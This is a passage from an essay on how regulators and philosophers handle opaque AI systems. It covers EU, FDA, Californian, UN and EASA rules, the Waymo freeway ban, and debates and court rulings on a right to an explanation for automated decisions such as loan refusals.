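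The law firm CMS attributes the delay partly to late standards and guidance. These matter a great deal because words like "appropriate" and "acceptable" give a provider little to test against. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidelines the Commission still has to issue, including some on Article 9(10), which lets companies combine the Act's risk management with procedures they already follow under other laws. Makers of medical devices will need the Article 9(10) guidelines. Cars and aircraft are mostly outside these articles because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws.

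### American medical devices, and changes agreed in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices that could do serious harm before a company may sell them. The company states an intended use and supplies evidence for it. For a mole classifier, the evidence would normally include clinical validation, comparing its labels with laboratory diagnoses for patients like those who will use the device.

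Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Novel devices and the riskiest ones need more evidence of their own. The 510(k) standard resembles the one NICE applied when it compared DERM with dermatologists, except that the baseline is another product. Small losses can add up over a series of such comparisons. If a classifier catches 95% of cancers and each of five successors is one percentage point worse than the last, each may look equivalent to its predecessor, but the fifth catches only 90%.

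The FDA's fullest advice on AI is a draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to the FDA's announcement, it recommends what companies should document and how they should manage a device from design through maintenance. One appendix gives an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how well it performs. Another appendix covers tests of whether people can use the device properly, which the Copenhagen trial suggests are worth doing. The advice is non-binding, and an FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, for guidance the agency will publish if it has the resources.

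The guidance on updates is final. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a company specifies future changes before making them. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again each time, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Any change outside the plan may need a new application. A plan has three parts, which might look like this for an invented mole classifier:

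| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retraining on more photographs of dark skin, with the same inputs, labels and patients |
| Protocol for making them | A test on cancers that the developers kept out of training, with a minimum sensitivity for each skin type, and a return to the old version if problems appear |
| Assessment of their impact | Whether an improvement on dark skin could come with more missed cancers on light skin |

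This handles updates well because the company tests the retrained network against a standard the FDA has already accepted, so nobody has to assume that an old test result still holds. The FDA doesn't need to know how retraining changed the weights.

A plan can still be too lenient if it permits many attempts. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing the test. A company that trained 20 unacceptable versions and tested each on a fresh sample would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one would pass. Reusing the same sample would create a different problem, since developers could gradually adapt the classifier to it. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter as that number grows.

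American law does favour explainable software in one case. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device, and so avoids FDA review, if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a mole classifier needs FDA review even if a doctor can check the basis for its output.

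### The conditions in which a car may drive itself

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to operate, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. It limits the system's use, as NICE's list of excluded lesions limits DERM's. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated the state's detailed rules on these domains in April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* is the DMV's summary, and its *Order to Adopt* contains the rules on deployment.

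A manufacturer must identify the domain and certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. It must also list common conditions, such as bad weather, in which the cars cannot drive reliably, and describe what they do when they encounter one, for example moving out of traffic and stopping. A manufacturer that sells driverless cars to the public in California must also teach buyers the domain and get them to accept its restrictions in an agreement. This would address Robbins's complaint about Tesla, but the rules do not cover driver-assistance software, which a human driver has to supervise.

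The manufacturer needs new approval to add an area or a type of road, to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or to remove a listed restriction. Waymo's domain grew through such approvals, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services. In 2022 the domain covered San Francisco and part of a neighbouring county. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and more of northern and southern California in November 2025.

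Before applying for a first permit, a maker of ordinary cars must complete at least 50,000 test miles on public roads throughout the intended domain. If no injury crash occurs in 50,000 miles, the rule of three puts the rate of such crashes below about 60 per million miles, a limit 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. That much testing can reveal a car that routinely drives badly, but it is too little to show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

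The DMV therefore also wants a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its stated use. The safety case must cover hardware and software faults, hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operations. The department may bring in outside experts to review it. The DMV also collects data on hard braking and on cars that get stuck, because these events happen more often than crashes and so provide more information per mile. DMV officials then decide whether the system poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury.

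Cities have little influence on that decision. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's latest expansion because driverless cars might block its trolley tracks, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars had stopped at intersections. CPUC staff replied that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that local control was outside the scope of their review. They asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions, and approved the expansion after it answered.

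The rules require manufacturers to submit many things, but not an explanation of why a car makes a particular turn. They deal with explanation mainly when something has gone wrong. Each car must store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. If makers of driverless trucks want to count test miles from other states, they must describe everything that contributed to each relevant system failure.

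### A competent and careful driver

International rules now set a standard for how well driverless cars must drive. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on technical requirements for vehicles, adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft its working party approved in January required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

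GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulations, track tests, tests on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after release as sources of evidence. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, an organised way of finding and dealing with hazards throughout the car's life. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the manufacturer describes the operational design domain, uses the safety case to show that it has tested the system enough for that domain, and corrects its list of hazards by investigating what happens on the road.

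Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these processes than on strict tests with a pass mark. This makes sense for an opaque system, because fixed tests would cover only the situations their designers had thought of, and developers could train a network to do well on them. But it also gives officials more to interpret, so two countries could disagree about the same safety case. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in automated driving, describes the rules as technology neutral in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). On that description, a car run by one large neural network has to meet the same standard as a car run by code that engineers can read.

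Britain uses almost the same standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles aimed at making driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to human drivers in general, so it doesn't directly show that its cars meet this standard.

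It is also unclear whether a car must match a careful driver in every situation or only over all its driving. In discussions on interpreting the UN rules, the engineering association SAE proposed that a weakness should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity within the declared domain make it one (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). This would suit an argument based on error rates, but it could excuse a car that drives very well on ordinary roads and badly in a rare situation that any careful person could handle. Waymo's cars had this problem on freeways.

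### How Waymo lost the freeways

Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on Californian freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The spring events in the table come from Waymo's recall report to the national road safety agency, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The dates of the two November incidents come from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

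| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricts freeway driving while it makes changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software in its cars and begins to return to freeways on 25 June. |
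| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. |

The California DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving without waiting for a crash. The rules let the department immediately narrow the conditions in which a company's cars may drive if it finds an "imminent hazard", and it found one here. A department spokesman told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), that the cars kept entering zones with construction workers in them despite the earlier corrections. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101 and called the episodes largely isolated. After the restriction, it also stopped its freeway rides in other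 states, but continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

Waymo's safety record leaves out freeways, so it doesn't count against the decision. The incidents don't provide an error rate, because the recall report doesn't count the closures that the cars handled correctly. Sixteen mistakes in 100 closures would be terrible, but sixteen in 100,000 might be better than people manage. Without that rate, the department had good reason to give weight to the fact that similar incidents followed after Waymo had identified the fault, changed the software and returned to the freeways.

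The specification failed to protect the workers because a written limit could work only if the car's software could recognise a closure. Waymo can keep a car inside a city with a map and a few lines of ordinary code. But a closure marked by cones can appear overnight and may not be on any map, so the car has to recognise it from its sensor readings, using the same kind of learned software whose mistakes the boundary is supposed to contain. The cars either did not detect that they had left the declared domain, if roadworks were outside it, or drove badly within it, if roadworks were inside. In Robbins's example, by contrast, the arena wall stops a fighting robot whether or not the robot detects it.

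The DMV's order replaced a limit that depended on the cars detecting roadworks with one that Waymo can draw on a map. The new limit is crude, since it also bans the cars from freeways with no roadworks, but it works even if the software is wrong. Other measures are more precise. After the May incidents, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures and enabled its remote staff to help more. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can send companies the boundaries of an area, and the companies must direct their cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Both measures depend on somebody reporting the hazard, so neither helps when a police officer has just begun to slow the traffic.

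An explanation would have been useful in June. The recall report attributes the incursions to software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These faults have different remedies, and the report's space for describing the cause is blank. Waymo changed both parts of the software. Its engineers may have known more than they wrote down, but nothing in the report would help an outsider predict whether the repair would work.

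To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. If officials wanted 95% confidence that a car enters no more than one closure in 1,000, then by the rule of three Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closures and no mistakes. Seven cars that meet the same cones on the same day would hardly count as seven independent encounters.

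### Aircraft, and checks on how developers train a network

Aviation regulators have long known that tests cannot show software fails less than once in a billion hours, so for critical software they rely heavily on how developers write it. Under DO-178C, the usual industry standard, developers trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and the functions whose failure would be most dangerous get the most thorough checks. This tracing doesn't work for a neural network, because no particular weight carries out a particular requirement.

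The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a replacement called learning assurance. This is a planned series of steps to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the network works well on data it has not seen. EASA set out the idea in concept papers, most recently in 2024, and opened a consultation on its first detailed proposals in November 2025. These proposals cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave more independent systems for later.

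An applicant specifies the operational domain of the whole system and a more detailed domain for the network. It then has to show that the training and test data cover the network's domain, including rare cases. The system should also monitor its own inputs during flight and alert people if these leave the range in which its performance is known. Waymo's cars lacked this check in practice. It should be easier to do for a few physical quantities than for a street scene. Proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks would fit well into such an application.

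EASA pays more attention to explanation than the DMV. It defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, at the right time and in the right amount of detail. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough information to find faults before release and after an incident. A pilot or air traffic controller needs an explanation they can use during the task, and the applicant must decide how much explanation each output requires.

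This is more reasonable than requiring an explanation of everything. A pilot who has ten seconds to avoid another aircraft is probably better served by a clear picture of where it is than by a list of the inputs that influenced the network. But Buijsman found in his review of the experiments that explanations often fail to help people decide when to rely on a system. An applicant would therefore have to test the explanation on pilots as well as the network on data. If the explanation made no difference in those tests, it's not obvious how it would improve safety.

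### Behaviour, development and use outside the stated purpose

| Regime | What the maker specifies | Main evidence | Who judges the remaining risk | Explanation of single outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 11 and 15 | Intended purpose | Risk management, technical documents, accuracy figures | The provider, and for medical devices a certification body too | Not under these articles |
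| FDA | Intended use and any planned changes | Clinical validation or comparison with an existing device | The FDA | Not in general |
| California DMV | Operational design domain | Test miles, a safety case, data on incidents | The DMV | No, but records from before a collision |
| UN driving rules | Operational design domain | A safety case, several kinds of test, monitoring | National authorities, in countries that approve vehicles before sale | Not among the main requirements |
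| EASA's proposals | Operational domains of the system and the network | Learning assurance, tests, monitoring | EASA | As much as the output and the user require |

None of these regulators accepts good test results alone. The FDA comes fairly close to doing so for a mole classifier, because a clinical study can measure the mistakes that matter most, but it also requires companies to control how they design and make their devices. Driving regulators use the careful driver as their standard for behaviour, but a new car cannot have driven far enough to prove that it meets this standard, so they rely on safety cases and management systems. EASA examines the development process most closely because the failures it worries about are the rarest.

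Checking the development process only partly solves the problem. Engineers have decades of experience with how ordinary code fails, but much less with learned software. D'Amour's experiments suggest that two teams could follow the same steps and get networks that behave differently in use. Regulators will have to learn from accidents and near misses whether companies with good procedures produce safer networks, which is one reason to require companies to report such events.

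The regimes differ most over what happens when somebody uses a product outside its stated purpose. Under the AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, and a company that turns an ordinary program into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. American law restricts what the maker of a medical device may claim, but generally leaves doctors free to use the device for other purposes if they judge it right. In California, the manufacturer of a self-driving car must certify that the car can't drive itself outside the conditions it was designed for.

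A doctor might photograph a dark streak under a fingernail, which DERM is not meant to assess. A European doctor would be breaking the instructions, while an American one would be relying on her own judgement about a product that nobody had tested for this. The patient might get the same false reassurance in either place. A program designed on the Californian principle would reject the photograph. That protects the patient better than a sentence in the manual, as long as someone has measured how often the program fails to recognise a nail.

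## Which decisions need reasons as well as reliable results?

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide who gets a loan, and it refuses Anna. The network has predicted repayment better than the bank's staff for years, but nobody can tell Anna why it refused her. Many people would say that the bank has treated her badly, however low the network's error rate is. Robbins agrees, although he defends the use of opaque systems to classify moles, and in several later papers he tries to explain why the two cases differ.

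### The decision and whoever makes it

In 2018 Floridi and colleagues proposed that AI should be "explicable", meaning that people could get a clear explanation of how it reached a decision. Microsoft and Google have similar principles. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks the requirement should apply to particular decisions rather than to AI, because whether a decision needs reasons doesn't depend on whether a person or a program makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but accepts "I don't know" if she suddenly starts dancing, and nobody would conclude from the first case that children in general must be explicable.

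When people are owed reasons for a decision, a good record does not replace them. If the best surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient and a nurse asked why, the nurse would not accept the answer that such a good surgeon must have been right. The bank gives Anna a similar answer when it cites the network's accuracy.

Robbins does not think a mole classification needs reasons. Doctors classify moles by looking at them and find it hard to say what a malignant one looks like, and nobody objects. He also sees no need for explanations from a program that detects credit card fraud, since the bank only locks the card until the customer confirms the payment.

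He says that decisions need reasons if they can cause harm, but this test doesn't separate the loan decision from the mole diagnosis. He assumes that the classifier can at worst cause a needless biopsy, whereas DERM can send a patient home with a melanoma. Another of his examples suggests a better test. If a program labels a man a dangerous criminal because of his race, using the label is wrong even if he is one. Similarly, Anna would have a complaint if the bank refused her because of her ethnicity, even if she would never have repaid the money, but a patient whose cancer a classifier catches for some odd reason would not. On this reading, a decision needs reasons if bad reasons can make it wrong even when the result is correct.

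### Would acceptable reasons make the program unnecessary?

One might expect Robbins to ask the bank for a network that explains its refusals. He argues instead that such a network would be pointless:

1. If a decision needs reasons, somebody must check that the program's reasons are acceptable.
2. To do this, they must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. If they know that, they can write those considerations into ordinary rules.

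Conclusion: they do not need machine learning.

If the network refused Anna a loan because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, and the bank knew this, it would throw the refusal out. If the reasons were her debts, savings, income and rent, the bank would probably accept it. But then, Robbins says, the bank could have written a rule about those four things in the first place.

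The third step is weak because a list of acceptable considerations doesn't determine which rule to use. Suppose the bank is willing to consider ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant. These distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of applicant. A rule approves some kinds and refuses the rest, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with more than 300 digits. All of them use only acceptable facts, but most would predict repayment very poorly. The bank can use machine learning to look for a good rule based on its records of past loans.

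The second step also requires too much. People can often recognise a bad reason without having a full list of good ones. The bank knows that it must not consider ethnicity and that height is irrelevant, but it may not know whether small regular savings predict repayment better than one large balance. The pneumonia researchers had no complete list of what predicts death either, yet they saw that the rule about asthma was dangerous as soon as they read it. Explanations let people use this kind of knowledge.

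Robbins considers explanations that nobody expected. If a diagnosis turned out to depend on the colour of a patient's eyes, doctors could test whether eye colour matters and, if so, add it to the ordinary rules. This works for one striking feature, but if the network's accuracy comes from thousands of small interactions, the resulting rules would be as hard to follow as the network itself.

Part of the argument still holds despite these objections. A bank that wants reasons it can check could train an interpretable model on facts it considers acceptable, as Rudin recommends, and would need an opaque model only if it predicted better. Robbins's more recent advice is similar. In 2019 he wanted to keep machine learning out of every decision that needs reasons, but by 2025 he advised people to avoid black-box models where they need to interpret the result.

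### Does the bank owe the explanation to Anna?

Robbins thinks an explanation should go to the loan officer, because its purpose is to keep a person in control who can accept, challenge or overrule the program's decision. If Anna learned that her debts were high compared with her income, she would not know whether they were high enough to justify a refusal. He allows in a footnote that she might need the information for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake.

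Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, replies that control is only one of two purposes. The other is to let people like Anna judge whether the system deserves their trust. To deserve it, the system must be competent and responsive to their interests. Anna may lack the expertise to judge an explanation by herself, but that only shows she needs more than the explanation. This seems right, since she might notice that the debt figure includes a loan she paid off last year, or show the letter to an adviser.

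Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, which holds unless something more important overrides it. A hospital might put accuracy first, and an emergency service might have no time for explanations. In practice this brings Cheon fairly close to Robbins, since both could accept an unexplained mole classifier.

Another defence of explicability adds it to the four traditional principles of medical ethics, which tell doctors to do good, avoid harm, respect patients' autonomy and be just. Critics object that explicability matters only as a means to the other four. Its defenders accept that it is a means but think it should still count as a principle, because people cannot apply the other four to a system they do not understand. They also answer the complaint that loan officers are opaque too. Even if an officer cannot give her real reasons, they say, others can often find them in her training,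 the bank's policies and the habits of her profession.

This is a good reason to want explanations, but justice doesn't always depend on them, as ProPublica's work on COMPAS shows. Outsiders can also examine the choices people made about a network's training data and what it should predict.

### Outputs that nobody can check

Robbins's later work is about what sort of output a machine should produce. *What machines shouldn’t do* gives objections to evaluations by machines besides the missing error rate. Robbins argues that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires and should not be in a position to change people's values. Robbins also argues that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot supply.

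Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, draws a related line between outputs that people can verify and outputs that they cannot.

| Kind of output | Example | How people can check it | What an explanation could add, according to Robbins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with an independent test | "This mole is cancerous" | A biopsy | Ideas for medical research |
| Move in a game | A chess move | Whether it helps to win | Lessons for players |
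| Ideal | "This is the best candidate" | No way to check | Nothing of ethical value |
| Generated text or images | A draft letter | People can check the facts in it, but there is no single correct letter | Little, if the letter serves its purpose |

Hiring scores are his main example of an ideal. Suppose a program ranks 100 applicants, and the company hires the first, who does well. This doesn't show that the program was right, because the other 99 never did the job and one of them might have done it better. Members of a hiring committee can also reasonably disagree about what makes a good candidate. Some academics count citations of a candidate's papers, for instance, while others prefer to read a sample of her writing. Most of the committee's work is arguing about such criteria, and a program that gives a criterion without a justification doesn't help with that. The program may also have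 learned its criterion from biased past decisions, as did an Amazon recruiting tool that favoured men.

The line is less sharp than in the table. A biopsy can show whether a mole labelled "cancerous" is cancer, but nobody takes a biopsy of a mole that DERM has cleared, so a missed cancer may stay hidden until it grows. A company could also replace "best candidate" with "will still work here in two years", which anyone can check, although it is not quite what the company wants to know.

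Robbins groups refused loans with the ideals, but whether someone repays a loan is a fact. The bank observes it only for people it approves. To learn about the others, it could lend to a random 100 of every 1,000 applicants whom the network would refuse. If 70 of them repaid, the bank would know that roughly 70% of the people it refuses would have repaid. It might still sensibly refuse them, because losing money on 30% of its loans would ruin it.

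The network's output would then be verifiable, with a measured error rate, but Anna would still have a complaint. She would probably have repaid the loan, and she cannot learn from the figures why the bank refused her. Verifying an output therefore doesn't settle whether the person affected deserves reasons.

### Can explanation tools supply the missing reasons?

Anna's bank could run LIME, or a similar tool called SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. Robbins doubts that this would help. He compares an explanation to a translation that nobody can check because nobody can read the original language. For hiring, it would be like asking a second committee to guess the first committee's reasons from only the applications and the result.

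He is especially worried about proxies. The bank would not give the network Anna's ethnicity, but the network might infer it from a combination of her name, address and other details. An explanation listing those details would look harmless unless somebody knew that together they indicated her ethnicity, and people use complex models to find patterns they would not have noticed themselves.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give a geometrical reason for caution, using a refused loan. LIME describes the network near one applicant with a straight line, but the network's real boundary between approval and refusal may be curved. To see what this could mean for Anna, suppose that the network in effect approves an applicant if

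income ≥ 20 + debt² / 20,

with both amounts in thousands of pounds. Anna earns £35,000 and owes £20,000, so she would need an income of £40,000. Close to her position, each £1,000 of debt raises the required income by about £2,000. A straight-line explanation would therefore advise her to pay off £2,500. If she did, the required income would fall to about £35,300, and the bank would refuse her again.

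That error is small, but it grows as Anna's income falls further below the required level. If she earned only £25,000, the same method would give £7,500 as the amount of debt to pay off, and she would still be about £2,800 short after paying it. The explanation would also be wrong for other people. For someone who owes £4,000, each £1,000 of debt raises the required income by only about £400.

Robbins goes too far, though, when he says nobody can assess these tools. Researchers can build a model that they know relies on people's addresses and see whether the tool reports it. Success with a simple model is weak evidence that the tool works on a complicated one. An explanation that shows Anna's address counted heavily also gives the bank good grounds to investigate, but one that doesn't mention her address proves very little.

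### What people can do with reasons

The arguments so far concern whether reasons help people judge a decision. A second group of arguments holds that people are entitled to reasons because of what they can do with them. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases the entitlement on "informed self-advocacy", which she divides into three abilities. Anna should be able to

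- give her views on what the lending rules ought to be;
- find out what would qualify her for a loan and plan accordingly;
- get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.

Vredenburgh argues that these abilities matter most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, secret model to evaluate teachers and used its results to help decide whom to fire. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

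Vredenburgh anticipates the reply that evidence of unfairness would be enough without reasons. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have known what to do with this evidence. They would have needed to know why the employers thought the score was relevant.

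She thinks institutions should describe the main rules and the reasons for them, but need not describe everything that happened inside the program. They should also provide free experts to help people use this information. That help would largely answer Robbins's objection that Anna couldn't judge her own debt ratio.

Vredenburgh also distinguishes between kinds of decision. For high-stakes decisions that distribute harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. She cites credit as an example of an entitlement, so Anna should be told why she was refused. A single job application has lower stakes, and she would require an explanation mainly when there are signs of discrimination. Robbins treats credit and job decisions alike.

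Buijsman brings together three related arguments, including those of Vaassen (2022) and Lazar (2024). Vaassen thinks people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. If Anna does not know what is keeping her from getting a loan, she cannot sensibly choose between saving for another year and giving up on nursing. Lazar argues that a bank that decides who can afford to retrain has power over people, and that this power must be legitimate even if the bank uses it for everyone's good. On his view, better predictions could not make up for a missing explanation.

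Chan (2023) argues that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment if they are to respect their patients' dignity and autonomy. This conflicts with Robbins's view of moles less than it seems to, because if DERM flags a mole and a biopsy finds melanoma, the doctor can explain the diagnosis from the biopsy. Chan's argument has more force when DERM discharges a patient, because then the label is all anyone can give her.

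Several philosophers deny that these arguments establish a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right would often be unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Cordasco and colleagues argue that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and people can check it. For some decisions, though, nobody knows the right criteria in advance, so decision-makers have to discover them. Insisting on reasons that people can check would then make the decisions less accurate, whoever makes them. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right, although legality, fairness or trust may still require explanations in particular cases.

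Their argument is stronger for hiring an inventor than for lending £10,000. Banks have a fairly good idea of what makes borrowers repay, and interpretable models predicted defaults as well as opaque ones in the FICO competition. Anna's bank would have to show that giving reasons would make its predictions less accurate.

### Publishing goals and error rates instead

Loi and colleagues (2021) and Buijsman (2024) propose a less demanding way to achieve many of the same goals. In Buijsman's version, an organisation would publish what its system is for, how the developers turned that goal into something measurable, how well the system performs, what biases it has, and how well human oversight and appeals work. This is roughly a specification plus test results. It could reveal, for instance, that Anna's bank had trained its network to predict profit instead of repayment, and so favoured customers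 who pay a lot of late fees.

Publicity of this kind has helped people. The Australian government used a program to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Vredenburgh describes how the program spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. If a waiter earned A$26,000 in half a year and then had no work, the program would treat him as earning A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which he earned nothing and was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest their debts without knowing anything more about how the program had handled their own cases.

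But that program used a formula that fits in one sentence, so anyone who knew it could work out what had gone wrong in a particular case. A neural network's published goal and error rate do not allow this, so they help Anna with only some complaints.

| Anna's complaint | What she needs to know | Is the published information enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank is pursuing the wrong goal | What the network learned to predict | Yes |
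| It wrongly refuses too many people from her ethnic group | Error rates for each group | Yes |
| It has the wrong figure for her income | The data it holds on her | No, but the bank can show her the data without explaining the network |
| Her debt paid for a course that will raise her income | How the debt affected her result | No |
| She does not know what to change | What would lead to an approval | Only in general terms |

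In the fourth complaint, Anna accepts the facts but objects to what the bank inferred from them, and here Buijsman sees no good alternative to an explanation. He considers a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer (2021) that would let people suggest a different rule and test it against the one in use. But with an opaque network, nobody knows exactly where the current rule draws the line, so it is hard to say how the new one differs or why it is better. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) similarly argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale, not just information about the system.

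Babic and colleagues would ask the bank to justify its use of the network, whether or not it can explain how the network works. They imagine a perfectly transparent program for allocating donated organs that weighs all the right medical facts but lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Understanding this program would make people trust it less. They argue that a reliable system should be judged by whether there are good ethical reasons for the way it distributes benefits and harms. They see this as a way to apply Robbins's idea that reasons belong to decisions. But justifying the overall pattern helps Anna no more than the error rate did, because a fair distribution of loans can include a mistaken refusal.

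The bank could avoid the problem by copying the health insurer that lets a program pay claims but not refuse them. Only a loan officer could then refuse an application, and she would have to give reasons. If 1,000 applications a month fell below the threshold for automatic approval and each took 20 minutes to review, the reviews would take about 333 hours a month, roughly two full-time jobs. The bank would also lose whatever accuracy the network adds in the cases that are hardest to judge.

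Anna could then argue with a person about the reasons for the decision. The network might still influence the officer, because she would know that every application on her desk had scored badly. The bank could mix in some unmarked high-scoring applications and see how often she refused them.

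## What do laws on explanation demand of an opaque system?

Anna may also have a legal right to reasons. Both the European Union and the United States require lenders to explain refusals, and neither makes an exception for programs that nobody can explain. The laws differ in what an explanation has to contain. A specification can usually supply part of it, such as which data the program receives, but it is harder to explain how those data led to the refusal.

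| Law | Who must explain | To whom | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation that makes an automated decision | The person it affects | The logic of the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | The organisation that uses it | How to interpret and use the output |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
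| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The applicant | The specific reasons for a refusal |
| Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act | The company that profiles a consumer | The consumer | The reason for the result and, if feasible, what would change it |

### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, forbids organisations to make decisions "based solely on automated processing" if the decisions significantly affect someone. It allows exceptions if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still contest the decision, give her own view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

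A lender could try to avoid these requirements by buying its scores from another company. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German company, tells banks how likely a person is to repay a loan. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

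If the judges had accepted this, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give one, because it had not refused the loan, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges therefore ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

They did not say how strong that reliance must be. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that they relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A bank that refuses 99% of low scorers is surely covered, but one that refuses 60% can't be certain whether it is.

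The GDPR's rule applies beyond credit. In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber about €825 million, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The regulator objected that Uber had not properly informed the drivers and that no person had adequately reviewed the decisions. A low error rate would not have excused either failure. Uber said it would appeal.

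### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the fullest ruling on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her finances too weak. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check. Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret and refused to add to what it had already told her.

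An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by telling CK little more than that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The company still supplied nothing new, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, so CK sued again. The next court noticed that the information CK had received showed her credit was very good, although the actual check had led to the refusal.

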